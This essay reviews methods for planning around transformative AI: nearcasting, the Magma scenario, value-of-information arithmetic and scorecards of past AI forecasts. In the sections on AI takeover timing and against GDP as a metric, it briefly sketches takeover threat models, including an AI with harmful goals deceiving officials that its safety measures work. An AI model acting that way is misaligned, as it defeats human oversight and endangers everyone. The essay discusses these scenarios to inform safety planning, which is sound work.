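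Nearcasting assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise "relatively similar" to today's, for example because companies develop it soon with methods like those they already focus on. The name comes from "nowcasting", as when the news site FiveThirtyEight estimated who would win an election if it were held that day, which is easier than predicting the result on the actual date.

Karnofsky's own nearcast is about an imaginary company called Magma, which he borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He made these assumptions:

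- Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI soon, say within a year, and they haven't already built it without noticing.
- Magma trains its AI by human feedback on a wide range of tasks, roughly by giving it a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
- Magma can delay deployment by 6 to 24 months for the sake of safety without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe system first.
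- AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial economic effect, but it can't fully automate science, and the economy isn't growing by more than 30% a year.
- People still can't say much about what is going on inside an AI model.

The limit on growth would let a "relatively similar" world change a lot. Even growth of 19% a year, which would begin a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, is below the limit. Karnofsky probably had far less growth in mind, since he said he expected other changes to be fairly minimal. Because "similar to today's" could describe very different worlds, anyone who uses the method should state which changes it leaves out.

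Karnofsky claimed three benefits for nearcasting, all of which he called speculative. One is that it gives planners a starting point. Once they know what they would do if transformative AI arrived in today's world, they can ask how the future is likely to differ and revise the plan. A treaty drafter might first write a treaty for the United States and China, then work out which clauses would fail if a third country caught up. The exercise is valuable only if she takes the second step. Otherwise she is just picturing AGI in the present, which is the habit Kokotajlo complained about.

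Nearcasting also directs attention to worlds where a lot is at stake. If transformative AI comes very soon, the world will probably be much like today's and people will have especially little time to react, so having thought things through in advance would be particularly useful.

Finally, planners can repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how their conclusions change. Karnofsky admitted that this isn't a great or even a good way to get feedback, but thought that planning for transformative AI offers few better ones. It still has an advantage over refining a picture of the world in thirty years, which nobody can check against events for a long time.

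He also expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards, because people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. He therefore bet on broad themes and avoided details. For example, people can reasonably predict that the world will warm over several decades, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day next month.

Karnofsky admitted that his assumptions don't fit his own forecast. If transformative AI is a year away and the world has hardly changed, the world must then change extremely fast. He expected the transition to be faster than most people imagine, but not quite that fast. He kept the scenario because a sudden transition is easier to picture and because an earlier arrival probably means a faster takeoff. He planned to relax the assumptions later.

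Karnofsky agreed that the world would change, so a useful criticism of nearcasting has to show that it gives bad advice. His hypothetical company, Magma, faces one decision about whether to deploy a very powerful system. In a slower takeoff, he wrote, a company might be deciding for the twentieth time that year whether to release a slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous system. Magma could postpone its decision until it had more evidence, but a company making twenty small decisions might need a standing rule about when to stop, because no single release would look alarming.

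People who assume the same background conditions also still have plenty to disagree about. Two researchers who worked through the Magma scenario put the company's chances of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future) at 25% and 56%. They were picturing nearly the same world, so most of the gap must come from disagreement about how hard it is to make AI safe.

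A commenter objected that the name "nearcasting" sounds like nowcasting, which has a record of success and decent feedback, even though nearcasting has poor feedback. The commenter suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. The objection is fair. An estimate of who would win an election today can be compared with the result if the election is tomorrow, but there will be no comparable way to test the story of Magma. The longer name also makes it clear that leaving out radical transformations is a choice. However, Karnofsky had already conceded that the feedback was poor, so the objection is more to the name than to the method.

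### Does effort count most in a world taken by surprise?

Karnofsky's point about high stakes leads to a more general argument. If transformative AI takes the world by surprise, few people will have prepared, so those who did will have unusually large influence. People planning now should therefore concentrate on that possibility even if it is fairly unlikely.

The argument is valid, because the value of preparing for a world depends on both its probability and how much the preparation would help, but its conclusion depends on the numbers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI takes the world by surprise, and that a team's work would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. In the other 80% of cases, many people are already working on the problem, and the same team would reduce the risk by only 0.2 points. Planning for surprise is then worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points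 on average, and planning for the likelier world is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the team could instead reduce the risk by 0.3 points in the likelier world, planning for that world would be worth more, at 0.24 points.

The argument depends more on advanced AI being neglected than on the world looking familiar. Since the summer of 2026, presidents, regulators and the heads of AI companies have talked publicly about the dangers of advanced AI. If it arrived next year, most of the world might still look familiar, but far fewer people would be surprised. That weakens the argument even for someone who expects advanced AI very soon.

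In its December 2025 article, Forethought accepted that safety work could have outsized influence if an intelligence explosion came without warning, because the work would be neglected. But it argued that people can have extra influence in other worlds too, because only people alive before the first big transformation can prepare for it, while later ones will have more people working on them and perhaps huge amounts of AI labour. Forethought also thought that, in practice, today's planners are often poorly placed to help in a world taken by surprise. It didn't think that focusing on such worlds was clearly wrong, but worried that they receive too much attention because they are easier to visualise.

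Forethought's reply is right that neglect alone doesn't give people leverage. A small group might be the only people who understand a danger and still have no way to make a company listen. Before relying on the leverage argument, a planner should be able to say whose decision she would change and how.

Forethought's research note on timelines, published a month later, adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Two researchers each estimated the chances of avoiding four other problems, such as a tiny group seizing control of the world's resources, and multiplied those chances. One arrived at 0.21 if AI research is fully automated by 2027 and 0.27 if it happens by 2035. The other arrived at 0.044 and 0.068. Their figures differ by a factor of about four or five, but both imply that a future without AI takeover would be worth more if automation came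 at the later date, by 29% on the first researcher's figures and 54% on the second's.

If that is right, and the two dates are equally likely, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if she could reduce the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. The researchers warned that estimates made on another day might have given a different ranking, so these thresholds are not very reliable. The method is still better than comparing risk reductions alone.

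The note concludes that the best date to plan for depends on what a person has to offer. An experienced safety researcher who can start immediately may do the most good by preparing for short timelines. Money is harder to use quickly, because new organisations have to hire and train people before they can spend tens of billions of dollars well. A researcher could therefore reasonably plan for a world much like today's even if her funder plans for 2035.

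## When an expected change matters for a plan

An expected change matters to a planner if it changes which of her available actions is best. A modest change can therefore matter when an enormous one doesn't. The researcher and her funder can agree about the future and still plan for different changes, because they have different choices to make.

Military planners have used a similar test for decades. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army. The end of the Cold War had made it risky to plan for a single most likely future, so the method starts from the assumptions behind an existing plan. An assumption is important if its failure would significantly change the plan. In his 2002 book on the method, Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing" and looks for those that are also vulnerable,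 meaning that something plausible could make them false.

For example, a team that tests AI models before release assumes that companies will give it access, and it would need a new plan if they stopped. It may also assume that office rents will stay stable, but higher rents would hardly alter its work. The team can use a list like Kokotajlo's to find such assumptions by asking, for each entry, which part of its plan would fail if that change happened.

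### What it is worth to know

Suppose a charity has to choose between two plans. Under plan A, it would send safety specialists to work with today's leading AI companies. Under plan B, it would train officials to supervise AI projects. The charity doesn't know whether governments will take control of those projects before advanced AI arrives. The numbers in this example are invented, and higher is better.

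| | Similar world | Changed world | Average, if the chance of change is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 40 | 82 |
| Plan B | 60 | 90 | 69 |
| Whichever plan is better | 100 | 90 | 97 |

If *p* is the chance of change, plan A is worth 100 − 60*p* on average and plan B is worth 60 + 30*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 4/9, or about 44%. The charity should therefore stay with plan A if a forecast raises the chance from 10% to 40%, but switch to plan B if a forecast raises it from 40% to 50%.

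The charity could also try to settle the question before choosing. The most it could expect to gain is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

EVPI = E[max U] − max E[U]

*U* is how good the outcome is, which depends on both the plan and the world. "Max" means choosing the best plan, and *E* means averaging over the possible worlds, weighted by their probabilities. In E[max U], the charity learns which world it is in before choosing the best plan for it, which gives 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 90 = 97. In max E[U], it must choose the plan with the best average before it knows, which gives 82. Settling the question first is therefore worth 97 − 82 = 15.

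All of that value comes from the cases where the charity would switch plans. If it learns that the world will stay similar, it continues with plan A and gains nothing. If it learns that governments will take over, which has a 30% chance, it switches to plan B and gains 50, so the expected gain is 15.

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from public health. Officials will adopt a policy to cut traffic pollution only if they expect it to prevent more than 500 strokes a year. The best estimate is 375, with a plausible range of about 120 to 800. If research put the figure at 300, officials would still reject the policy and the research would gain nothing, but if it put the figure at 700, they would adopt the policy and prevent 200 more strokes a year than the minimum that justifies it.

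*A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) notes that the value of perfect information can't be negative, since a planner can always ignore what she learns. It adds that the difference between a decision's value with and without the information isn't always the most she should pay for it, because that also depends on her attitude to risk. The claim that the value can't be negative applies to a single decision-maker. If everybody learned that governments were about to take over AI projects, companies might hurry to finish theirs first, and the charity could end up worse off.

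Real forecasts are also imperfect. Suppose a forecaster is right 80% of the time, whether or not a takeover happens. If she predicts a takeover, its chance rises from 30% to about 63%, and the charity should switch to plan B. Her advice is worth 6.4, less than half the value of certainty. Advice from a forecaster who is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because her warning would raise the chance only to 39%, below the 44% at which the charity should switch.

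If there were also a 30% chance of a deep recession that would lower the value of both plans by 50, whatever governments do, the charity's expected results would fall by 15. Plan A would still be 40 better in a similar world, and plan B would still be 50 better in a changed one, so knowing whether the recession was coming wouldn't help the charity choose between them. The same would be true of a larger recession that lowered the value of both plans by 500.

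Forethought informally claims that understanding which AI transformations will come first would guide action at least as much as understanding timelines. The order passes the decision test because the three paths Forethought describes call for different work. But the comparison with timelines is hard to assess without an estimate of how much worse each kind of work would do on the wrong path.

### Timing, influence and lasting effects

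A planner needs to know whether a change would reverse her choice, and also whether it will come before the point of no return. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that this point could come years before any AI holds political power. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, other developers are about to build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. An international AI agency founded a year later would be a large change, but it would come too late to help.

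He adds that people's influence over the outcome might disappear gradually over several years, and might already have begun to. In that case, planners should give changes less weight the later they come, instead of ignoring everything after a single date. For example, if influence fell evenly from full strength in 2028 to nothing in 2032, half of it would be left when a change came in 2030.

It also matters whether a planner can influence the change or only adapt to it. In Dewar and colleagues' terms, a shaping action tries to prevent or bring about the failure of an assumption, and a hedging action prepares for its possible failure. If the charity could cut the chance of a government takeover from 30% to 20%, plan A's expected value would rise from 82 to 88, so doing so would be worth up to 6 points of effort. A small charity probably couldn't do this, but it could hedge by training a few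 officials while working mainly with companies.

Some changes fade before a plan depends on them. A two-year slump in AI investment that began in 2027 might have little effect on a treaty that negotiators hoped to sign in 2035. But a temporary change can have permanent effects if someone makes an irreversible decision while it lasts. A month of public anger could affect AI policy for 20 years if parliament votes on a 20-year AI law during that month.

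Even a lasting change may not require action today. Suppose the charity could start with plan A and switch to plan B after a takeover, losing 20 by switching. It would then end up with 70 in the changed world instead of 40, and starting with plan A would be worth 91 on average. Settling the question in advance would be worth only 6, compared with 15 if the charity couldn't switch. If switching were instant and lost nothing, settling the question in advance would be worth nothing.

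Early action is therefore most important when switching is slow or expensive. Training an official might take three years, and by then an AI project could be finished. Dewar and colleagues recommend choosing signposts, which are events that clearly show an assumption is becoming more vulnerable. For the charity, a bill to nationalise AI companies might be one. But if such a bill usually appeared six months before the takeover and the charity needed three years to respond, the warning would come too late to be useful. A planner can rule out waiting in some cases by comparing the warning time with the time she needs, though deciding whether to defer a whole line of work raises further questions.

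### Why economic size is a poor guide

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo opposed the common practice of judging the importance of AI's effects by how much they add to economic growth. He argued that world output is only loosely connected to the point of no return, and that this point will probably come before growth speeds up.

He criticized Christiano's definition of slow takeoff. He also disputed an inference people had put to him in conversation, that because progress is usually continuous, anyone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 should give nearly a 50% chance to 8% annual growth by 2025. The world economy grew by roughly 3% in 2025. If the inference were sound, that would be strong evidence against transformative AI by 2032.

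Kokotajlo replied that faster growth and a point of no return could result from different AI abilities, with different delays. Suppose AI systems that can transform the economy exist in 2030, but building the factories and robots takes five years. Systems that can win a political struggle exist in 2032 and need one year to do it. The point of no return then comes in 2033, two years before growth speeds up, even though the economically useful systems came first.

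He gave several reasons why political or military effects might come sooner. AI has to be cheaper than the people who do ordinary jobs before it can automate them, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant adviser. Conquest can also be quick, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system with harmful goals might only have to persuade officials, rather than conquer anything. It could tell them that its safety measures worked and that the critics were paranoid, which some respected people would probably be saying anyway. Rival powers might also keep their best AI to themselves, so the economy would gain little from it.

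These scenarios show convincingly that the point of no return need not coincide with faster growth. They are weaker support for his claim that the point of no return will *probably* come first. He noted that having more than one scenario makes it more likely that at least one happens, but the same is true of any long list, and somebody could also list many ways AI would raise growth while people still had plenty of control.

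Kokotajlo's historical precedent is also weaker. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Kokotajlo concluded that the point of no return for everyone else had passed before growth accelerated. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Against GDP* replied that growth was already unusually fast by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, which was fast by historical standards, and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. The commenter suggested that a modern equivalent would be US output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7, with events becoming obviously strange during the second doubling.

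Kokotajlo answered that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, and that his main points still hold under that measure. But he accepted that the history was weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between growth and the point of no return.

According to Kokotajlo's later review in the LessWrong copy, Christiano wasn't convinced either. He still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could deploy each generation widely in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. This is a serious reply because such rapid deployment would shorten the economic delay that Kokotajlo's argument relies on. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Companies release new models quickly, but McKinsey found no increase in the share of firms reporting any effect on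 profit.

Regulation could lengthen the delay between the arrival of very capable AI and its effect on economic growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* points out that governments might stop AI from transforming industries such as housing and medicine. Very capable AI could then exist for years without making everybody rich, and a planner watching only growth figures would miss its arrival.

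One reader in the LessWrong comments was about 80% confident that language models would *not* push annual growth above 20% within ten years. They also gave about an 80% chance that risks from AI persuasion would materialise in that time, for example through influence on major political outcomes. Someone who asked only about growth would have wrongly concluded that the reader expected a fairly uneventful decade.

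Kokotajlo proposed judging takeoff by conditions in the period before the first major point of no return:

- whether smaller failures give people a chance to learn before a catastrophic one
- whether the important AI systems are diverse or are all variants of one model
- whether many people are worried about the risks
- whether many projects are close to the frontier or only a few
- whether important events are happening so fast that the situation differs from what planners expected

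These conditions bear more directly on decisions than output does. For example, if every important system is a variant of one model, a single hidden flaw could affect all of them, and a safety team might do best to study that model intensively. Kokotajlo wanted to define slow takeoff by how far the conditions are met, which seems confusing because many projects could be close to the frontier even during a very fast takeoff. Planners would do better to ask about each condition separately and use "slow" only to describe speed.

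Readers suggested other measures. Kokotajlo agreed that AI companies' share prices would be significantly better than world output, though still not great. Share prices respond to expected profits, so they could rise before the economy changes, but they might reveal little about a secret government project. Another reader proposed asking whether influential people expect a transformative ability at least a year before someone builds it. The answer bears directly on whether there will be time to react. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* instead uses the share of cognitive tasks that AI *could* automate. This measure avoids the delay in adoption, but it still doesn't show when people lose influence.

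Economic growth is still the right thing to watch for some plans. A finance ministry setting pension contributions for the next thirty years should track output closely, but a change in how AI laboratories handle security might not affect its decision.

### Persuasion tools, government control and cheap energy

Three entries from Kokotajlo's 2020 list show how the tests work together.

| | Persuasion tools | Government control of AI projects | Cheap energy |
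|---|---|---|---|
| Whose plan would change? | People who depend on public opinion or officials' judgment | People who work through AI companies | Some treaty drafters and forecasters of computing costs |
| In time to matter? | Probably | Probably, if it happens at all | Uncertain |
| Open to influence? | Yes, through AI companies and laws | Yes, especially its terms | Very little for most planners |
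| Lasting? | Unclear | Probably for years | Probably |
| Early action needed? | Often | Often | Seldom |

Kokotajlo thought strong persuasion tools could help governments control their populations, companies control their employees, or one side in a conflict recruit spies from the other. A group that wants an AI safety law might have to choose between building public support for five years and pushing for a modest law now. If its opponents will soon be able to change voters' minds easily, pushing for the modest law now looks better. The same tools may not affect the plans of a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models.

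How much the group should worry depends on how long the effects last. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of AI's effect on political attitudes had worn off within months, so there is reason to doubt that public support will collapse. But an effect that lasts only until an election or a vote in parliament could still change the result.

Kokotajlo's essay on the date of AI takeover describes a future in which persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risks seriously. He adds that the people trying to reduce those risks might also become worse at seeking the truth. A group might not notice that its judgment had deteriorated, so waiting for obvious damage would be unwise. It could agree now on how to check important claims, which takes little effort and would be useful even if AI turns out to be less persuasive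 than expected.

Government control of AI companies is more likely to change plans that depend on access to those companies. A safety researcher who relies on friendly company staff might suddenly need a security clearance and be unable to publish her results, so she would have good reason to build relationships with officials beforehand. But governments have so far mostly obtained promises and information from AI companies, so she should prepare for a takeover without basing her main plan on one.

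Planners may have more influence over the terms of government control than over whether it happens. A legislature could require in advance that outside safety experts be able to inspect any government AI project, which would be much harder to arrange during a military crisis. Government control could also still be in place when advanced AI arrives. The US government kept a monopoly on nuclear reactors from the Manhattan Project until 1954, and advanced AI might arrive well within a similar period.

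Some plans can work only if governments act. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, sets out a policy pathway to delay superintelligence, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. If adoption is very unlikely, working out the details could achieve little, however good the plan is. But officials can hardly adopt a plan that nobody has written, so the work may itself make adoption more likely.

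Cheap energy might transform the economy more than persuasion tools would, since it could lower the price of nearly everything. Kokotajlo lists fusion power and cheap solar energy among the possible sources. Prices of important resources have fallen quickly before. Aluminium, for example, fell from $12 a pound in 1880 to 78 cents in 1893.

Cheaper energy would probably have only a modest direct effect on AI. Kokotajlo's impression was that energy, raw materials and unskilled labour together make up less than half the cost of computing. He cited an unofficial 2010 analysis in which hardware accounts for 57% of the cost of running a data centre, and energy, cooling, networking equipment and other infrastructure make up the rest. If energy were 20% of the total and its price fell by 90%, computing would become 18% cheaper. If the cost of computing halves every two years, that is about seven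 months of ordinary progress. Even if everything except the hardware became free, the saving would be 43%, or about 19 months of progress.

Seven months would rarely change what a safety researcher does, given how uncertain timelines already are. The calculation could be misleading, though, if companies can't get enough electricity at *any* price. A new source of power might then let them build data centres years earlier, and electricity's share of their costs would greatly understate its importance. Kokotajlo also noted that energy would become a larger part of the cost if hardware progress stalled.

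The location of cheap power might matter more than its price. If cheap power were available mainly in a few countries, data centres might move there, and a treaty that covered only the United States and China could miss much of the world's computing power. The treaty's drafters should then ask where the power stations will be, though most other people working on AI safety could ignore the question.

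### Guesses, different options and a low bar

The decision test depends on payoffs that nobody knows. In the charity's case, plan A might be worth either 60 or nothing in a changed world. At a 30% chance of change, plan A is the better choice in both cases, although in the second it leads plan B by only 70 to 69. But knowing in advance whether the world will change would be worth 9 in the first case and 27 in the second. A planner can therefore be much more confident about which plan to choose than about how much to spend on forecasting.

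A planner can look for the estimate that would change her decision if it were wrong. She doesn't have to know whether plan A would be worth 40 or 60 after a government takeover if she would choose it either way. She does need a better estimate of the chance of a takeover if it is close to 44%, because a small error could lead her to choose the wrong plan.

The available options matter as much as the payoffs. In the recession example, leaving aside government control, plan A might be worth 100 without a recession and 50 with one. A planner with no way to prepare has nothing to decide, so a forecast is of no use to her. Another planner facing the same recession could build a reserve fund that costs 8 and cancels the whole loss. At a 30% chance of recession she should build it, because it guarantees her 92 instead of an average of 85. If she could find out in advance whether a recession was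 coming, she would build the fund only when she needed it and would average 97.6, so the forecast is worth 5.6 to her.

*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that information is more valuable to someone who faces an additional, separate decision, when the payoffs of the decisions add up. A government deciding on both chip exports and safety testing may therefore have more use for a forecast than an agency deciding only on testing. An extra option within the *same* decision can make information less valuable. If the charity found a plan worth 95 in both worlds, it would choose that plan, and settling the question of government control would be worth only 3.5 instead of 15.

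The test can also set a bar as low as Kokotajlo's, because nearly any change would alter some small decision, such as which conference to attend. Dewar and colleagues avoid this by asking for *significant* changes to a plan, but planners must still decide what counts as significant. One reasonable bar is the cost of investigating the question. Jackson and colleagues apply this to research, where a study is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. In the charity's example, each percentage point of probability up to the tipping point adds half a point to the value of settling the question. If a proper investigation costs 2 points, a change of this kind with less than a 4% chance of happening isn't worth investigating.

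Unlikely changes can still matter together. Suppose each of Kokotajlo's 47 entries had a 1% chance of happening and affected a separate decision with the same payoffs as the charity's. Learning whether any one of them will happen would be worth only half a point, too little to justify a full investigation, but learning this for all 47 would be worth 23.5 points. The charity could sensibly spend an afternoon checking which entries would change its plans, though it would be right not to commission a study of each.

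## What was expected from 2020 on and what had happened by 2026

Kokotajlo published his list six and a half years ago. That list, his 2021 essay about the years up to 2026, his team's *AI 2027* and Karnofsky's 2022 nearcast are all old enough to check against events. Kokotajlo expected a changed world and Karnofsky assumed a familiar one, so checking their texts tests both approaches.

### Scoring the 2020 list

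The scores below are editorial judgements, not Kokotajlo's. An entry counts as having happened if what it describes took place or came into use between June 2020 and late 2026, on a scale that affected people outside a laboratory. A trend that had already begun must have continued. An entry counts as having partly happened if a substantial but weaker version of it exists. Early research and isolated cases don't count.

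| Group | Happened | Partly happened | Not happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to AI | research tools; concentrated chip-making | much better computing hardware; spare hardware for running AI | stalled hardware progress; nanofactories and advanced 3D printing; very cheap resources; too little hardware for finished software |
| Technical tools | theorem provers; AI that understands language | prediction tools; persuasion tools; tools for inspecting AI systems | new ways to make binding commitments; better coordination tools |
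| Human effectiveness | new best strategies for influencing AI; global catastrophe | worse collective reasoning; new addictions | drugs that improve thinking; genetic enhancement; economic collapse; scientific stagnation |
| Attitudes toward AGI | public attention; investment; harbinger; warning shot | new ideologies | none |
| Precursors to AGI | none | brain–machine interfaces; weak AGI; automation of labour | brain scanning; understanding of neurons; useful lab-grown brain tissue; expensive AGI; slow AGI |
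| Balance of power | large war | leak of AI research; stronger espionage; more surveillance; autonomous weapons; shift between governments and companies | stronger counterespionage; destruction of a key location; new national AI hub; regime change in a major country; world government |
| **Total** | **11** | **16** | **20** |

The list's clearest success is AI that understands ordinary language. The list appeared only three weeks after OpenAI described GPT-3, an early large language model. Kokotajlo suggested that software that completes code could multiply programmers' productivity, and AI systems now write most of the new code at Anthropic.

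Theorem provers have also arrived. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs that a computer could check. Mathematicians have since begun to use such systems in research.

The prediction that chip-making would be concentrated came true, but it was easier to get right because a handful of factories already made all the important AI chips in 2020. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, still makes nearly all the most advanced ones.

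Two of the eleven are upheavals unrelated to AI. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began the largest war in Europe since 1945. Kokotajlo listed a pandemic as one example of a global catastrophe, and COVID-19, which had killed fewer than half a million people when he published the list, went on to kill many millions.

Investment in AI grew enormously, though mostly through companies rather than the national megaprojects Kokotajlo imagined. These companies' customers now pay for part of it. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026.

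The entries that partly came true are the hardest to score. Today's systems don't quite fit the description of weak AGI, because they beat skilled people at some tasks and can't do others at all. In the entry on addiction, he cited an average of 144 minutes a day on social media and a clear upward trend. A 2025 survey put the average at about 141 minutes, so the trend seems to have stopped. But many people have become attached to chatbots, which barely existed in 2020.

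Most of the entries that haven't happened would require either a scientific breakthrough or a transformation of the world's governments. Nobody has built a nanofactory, a machine that would assemble products from molecular parts. Brain emulation is not yet possible, since researchers can map a fly's brain but not a person's. A world government looks no closer than it did in 2020, and the two leading AI powers have agreed only to keep talking.

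Another judge could easily reach a different total. Excluding the pandemic and concentrated chip-making, because both had begun before June 2020, would leave nine successes, while accepting every partial success would give 27. Kokotajlo said that he spent only a few seconds on each of his probabilities and that the criteria for whether an entry had happened were ambiguous.

Eleven of the 47 entries happened in six and a half years. If every entry had the same constant chance of happening each year, that chance would be about 4%, twice the illustrative rate used earlier to show how waiting changes the odds. However, the most likely entries tend to happen first, so the rate for the remaining ones is probably lower.

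Kokotajlo's probabilities may have been more reliable than his suspicion that the futures generated from them were too crazy. Their average of 20% implies about nine changes, and eleven have already happened, even though most forecasters think advanced AI is still to come.

### Which of the changes altered plans for AI?

Kokotajlo asked users of his button how likely each entry was to happen "in a strategically relevant way". Eight of the eleven probably meet that standard. Most safety researchers now work on language models because those are what companies build, whereas in 2020 a researcher could reasonably have concentrated on agents that learn by playing games. AI research tools have changed how the companies plan their own work. The harbinger, the warning shot, and the growth in attention and investment brought new laws and regulators, which created new ways to influence AI. Concentrated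 chip-making allowed the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which would have been much harder if dozens of countries could make them.

The other three had little effect on plans for AI. Most alignment research consists of experiments on models, so theorem provers have helped with only a small part of it. The pandemic contributed to a chip shortage but changed few AI plans for long. The war in Ukraine sped up the development of drones that can steer themselves to a target, which matters a great deal to military planners. It also threatened chip-making, because Ukraine supplied about half of the purified neon used in the lasers that print circuits, but manufacturers found enough elsewhere.

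So the changes that mattered most came from AI itself, people's reactions to it, or the supply of AI chips. This favours the arguments about weaker systems and public reactions over the argument that a long wait brings wars and other upheavals. But two upheavals are a tiny sample, and both could have turned out differently. For example, a war over Taiwan instead of Ukraine might have cut off most of the world's advanced chips.

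The results are also evidence against the view of the reader who told Kokotajlo in 2020 that he didn't expect strategically relevant differences by default. If advanced AI had arrived in late 2026, a safety researcher or regulator would have had to replace much of a plan made in 2020. The reader's expectation would have been more accurate for schools, courts and most workplaces.

### "What 2026 looks like"

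In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published an essay describing one plausible course of events for each year from 2022 to 2026. He made his best guess about the first year, then guessed what would follow from it, and so on. With that many details, some were certain to be wrong.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the first three years. Its totals contain an addition mistake, so the totals below are the sums of its yearly figures.

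| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of Kokotajlo's predictions that were fully correct fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Some of his successes were very specific, such as his estimate of the computing power that the largest training run would use by 2024. The evaluator's impression was that he did better on technical claims than on broader effects on society.

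The grades are rough because the evaluator spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. An AI model also graded predictions for 2022 and 2023, and its correctness scores differed from the evaluator's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. However, the model couldn't search the web, so some of the gap reflects missing information.

Kokotajlo assessed his own essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had predicted that developers would move from chatbots to systems that write notes to themselves, and then to groups of AI agents that check each other's work. That is roughly what happened, though he thought he had been lucky with the exact years. He had also expected AI to have no visible effect on economic growth by 2026.

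Developers got there by training language models on problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He had expected them to use games such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray each other. A safety team that had built all its tests around games would have had to start again, but preparing for language-model agents in general would have left it well placed.

Kokotajlo's predictions about politics were less accurate. He expected a flood of AI propaganda, and thought that by 2026 liberals and conservatives would be using separate internet platforms, each with its own AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists the missing propaganda among the essay's few errors, along with the timing of American chip restrictions, which he predicted for mid-2024 but which came in late 2022. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about propaganda, but that the effect could be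 larger than it looks because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He also suggested that technology companies had become less willing to take sides openly in politics.

Someone who used the essay to plan in 2021 would therefore have anticipated the AI systems of 2026 well but misjudged the society around them. They might, for example, have spent years preparing for a divided internet.

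We may also be too impressed by the one essay that people remember. If a hundred forecasters each had a 5% chance of doing this well by luck, about five of them would, and we would hear mostly about those five. *2025 in AI predictions* collects less successful examples. One forecaster expected an AI to score 75% on a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, when the best score was 37.2%. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has a mixed record so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, which was that open-source models would fade.

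### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* became famous before anyone could know how accurate it would be, so this problem affects its record less. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the numerical predictions *AI 2027* made for 2025 with what happened. It estimates a score for each prediction, where 1 means progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means it was half as fast. The team then averaged the scores within categories and combined the categories.

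The overall result was about 65% of the predicted pace. Some examples show how much the individual results varied:

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
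| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends heavily on how the team combined the scores. Its category averages gave 58–66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered less central than AI's abilities. An error in the original scenario's published graph also made a difference. METR's measure of the length of coding tasks AI can complete was advancing at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of the team's central model.

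*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, found that real events were about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. The scenario was then about six months old, which implies progress at a little over 80% of the scenario's pace, near the top of the team's range.

The AI Futures Project uses the pace to adjust its dates. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and had AI fully automate coding about 21 months later, around the start of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, 21 months becomes about 32, which moves the date to late 2027. The same calculation moves superintelligence from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved both dates later still, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

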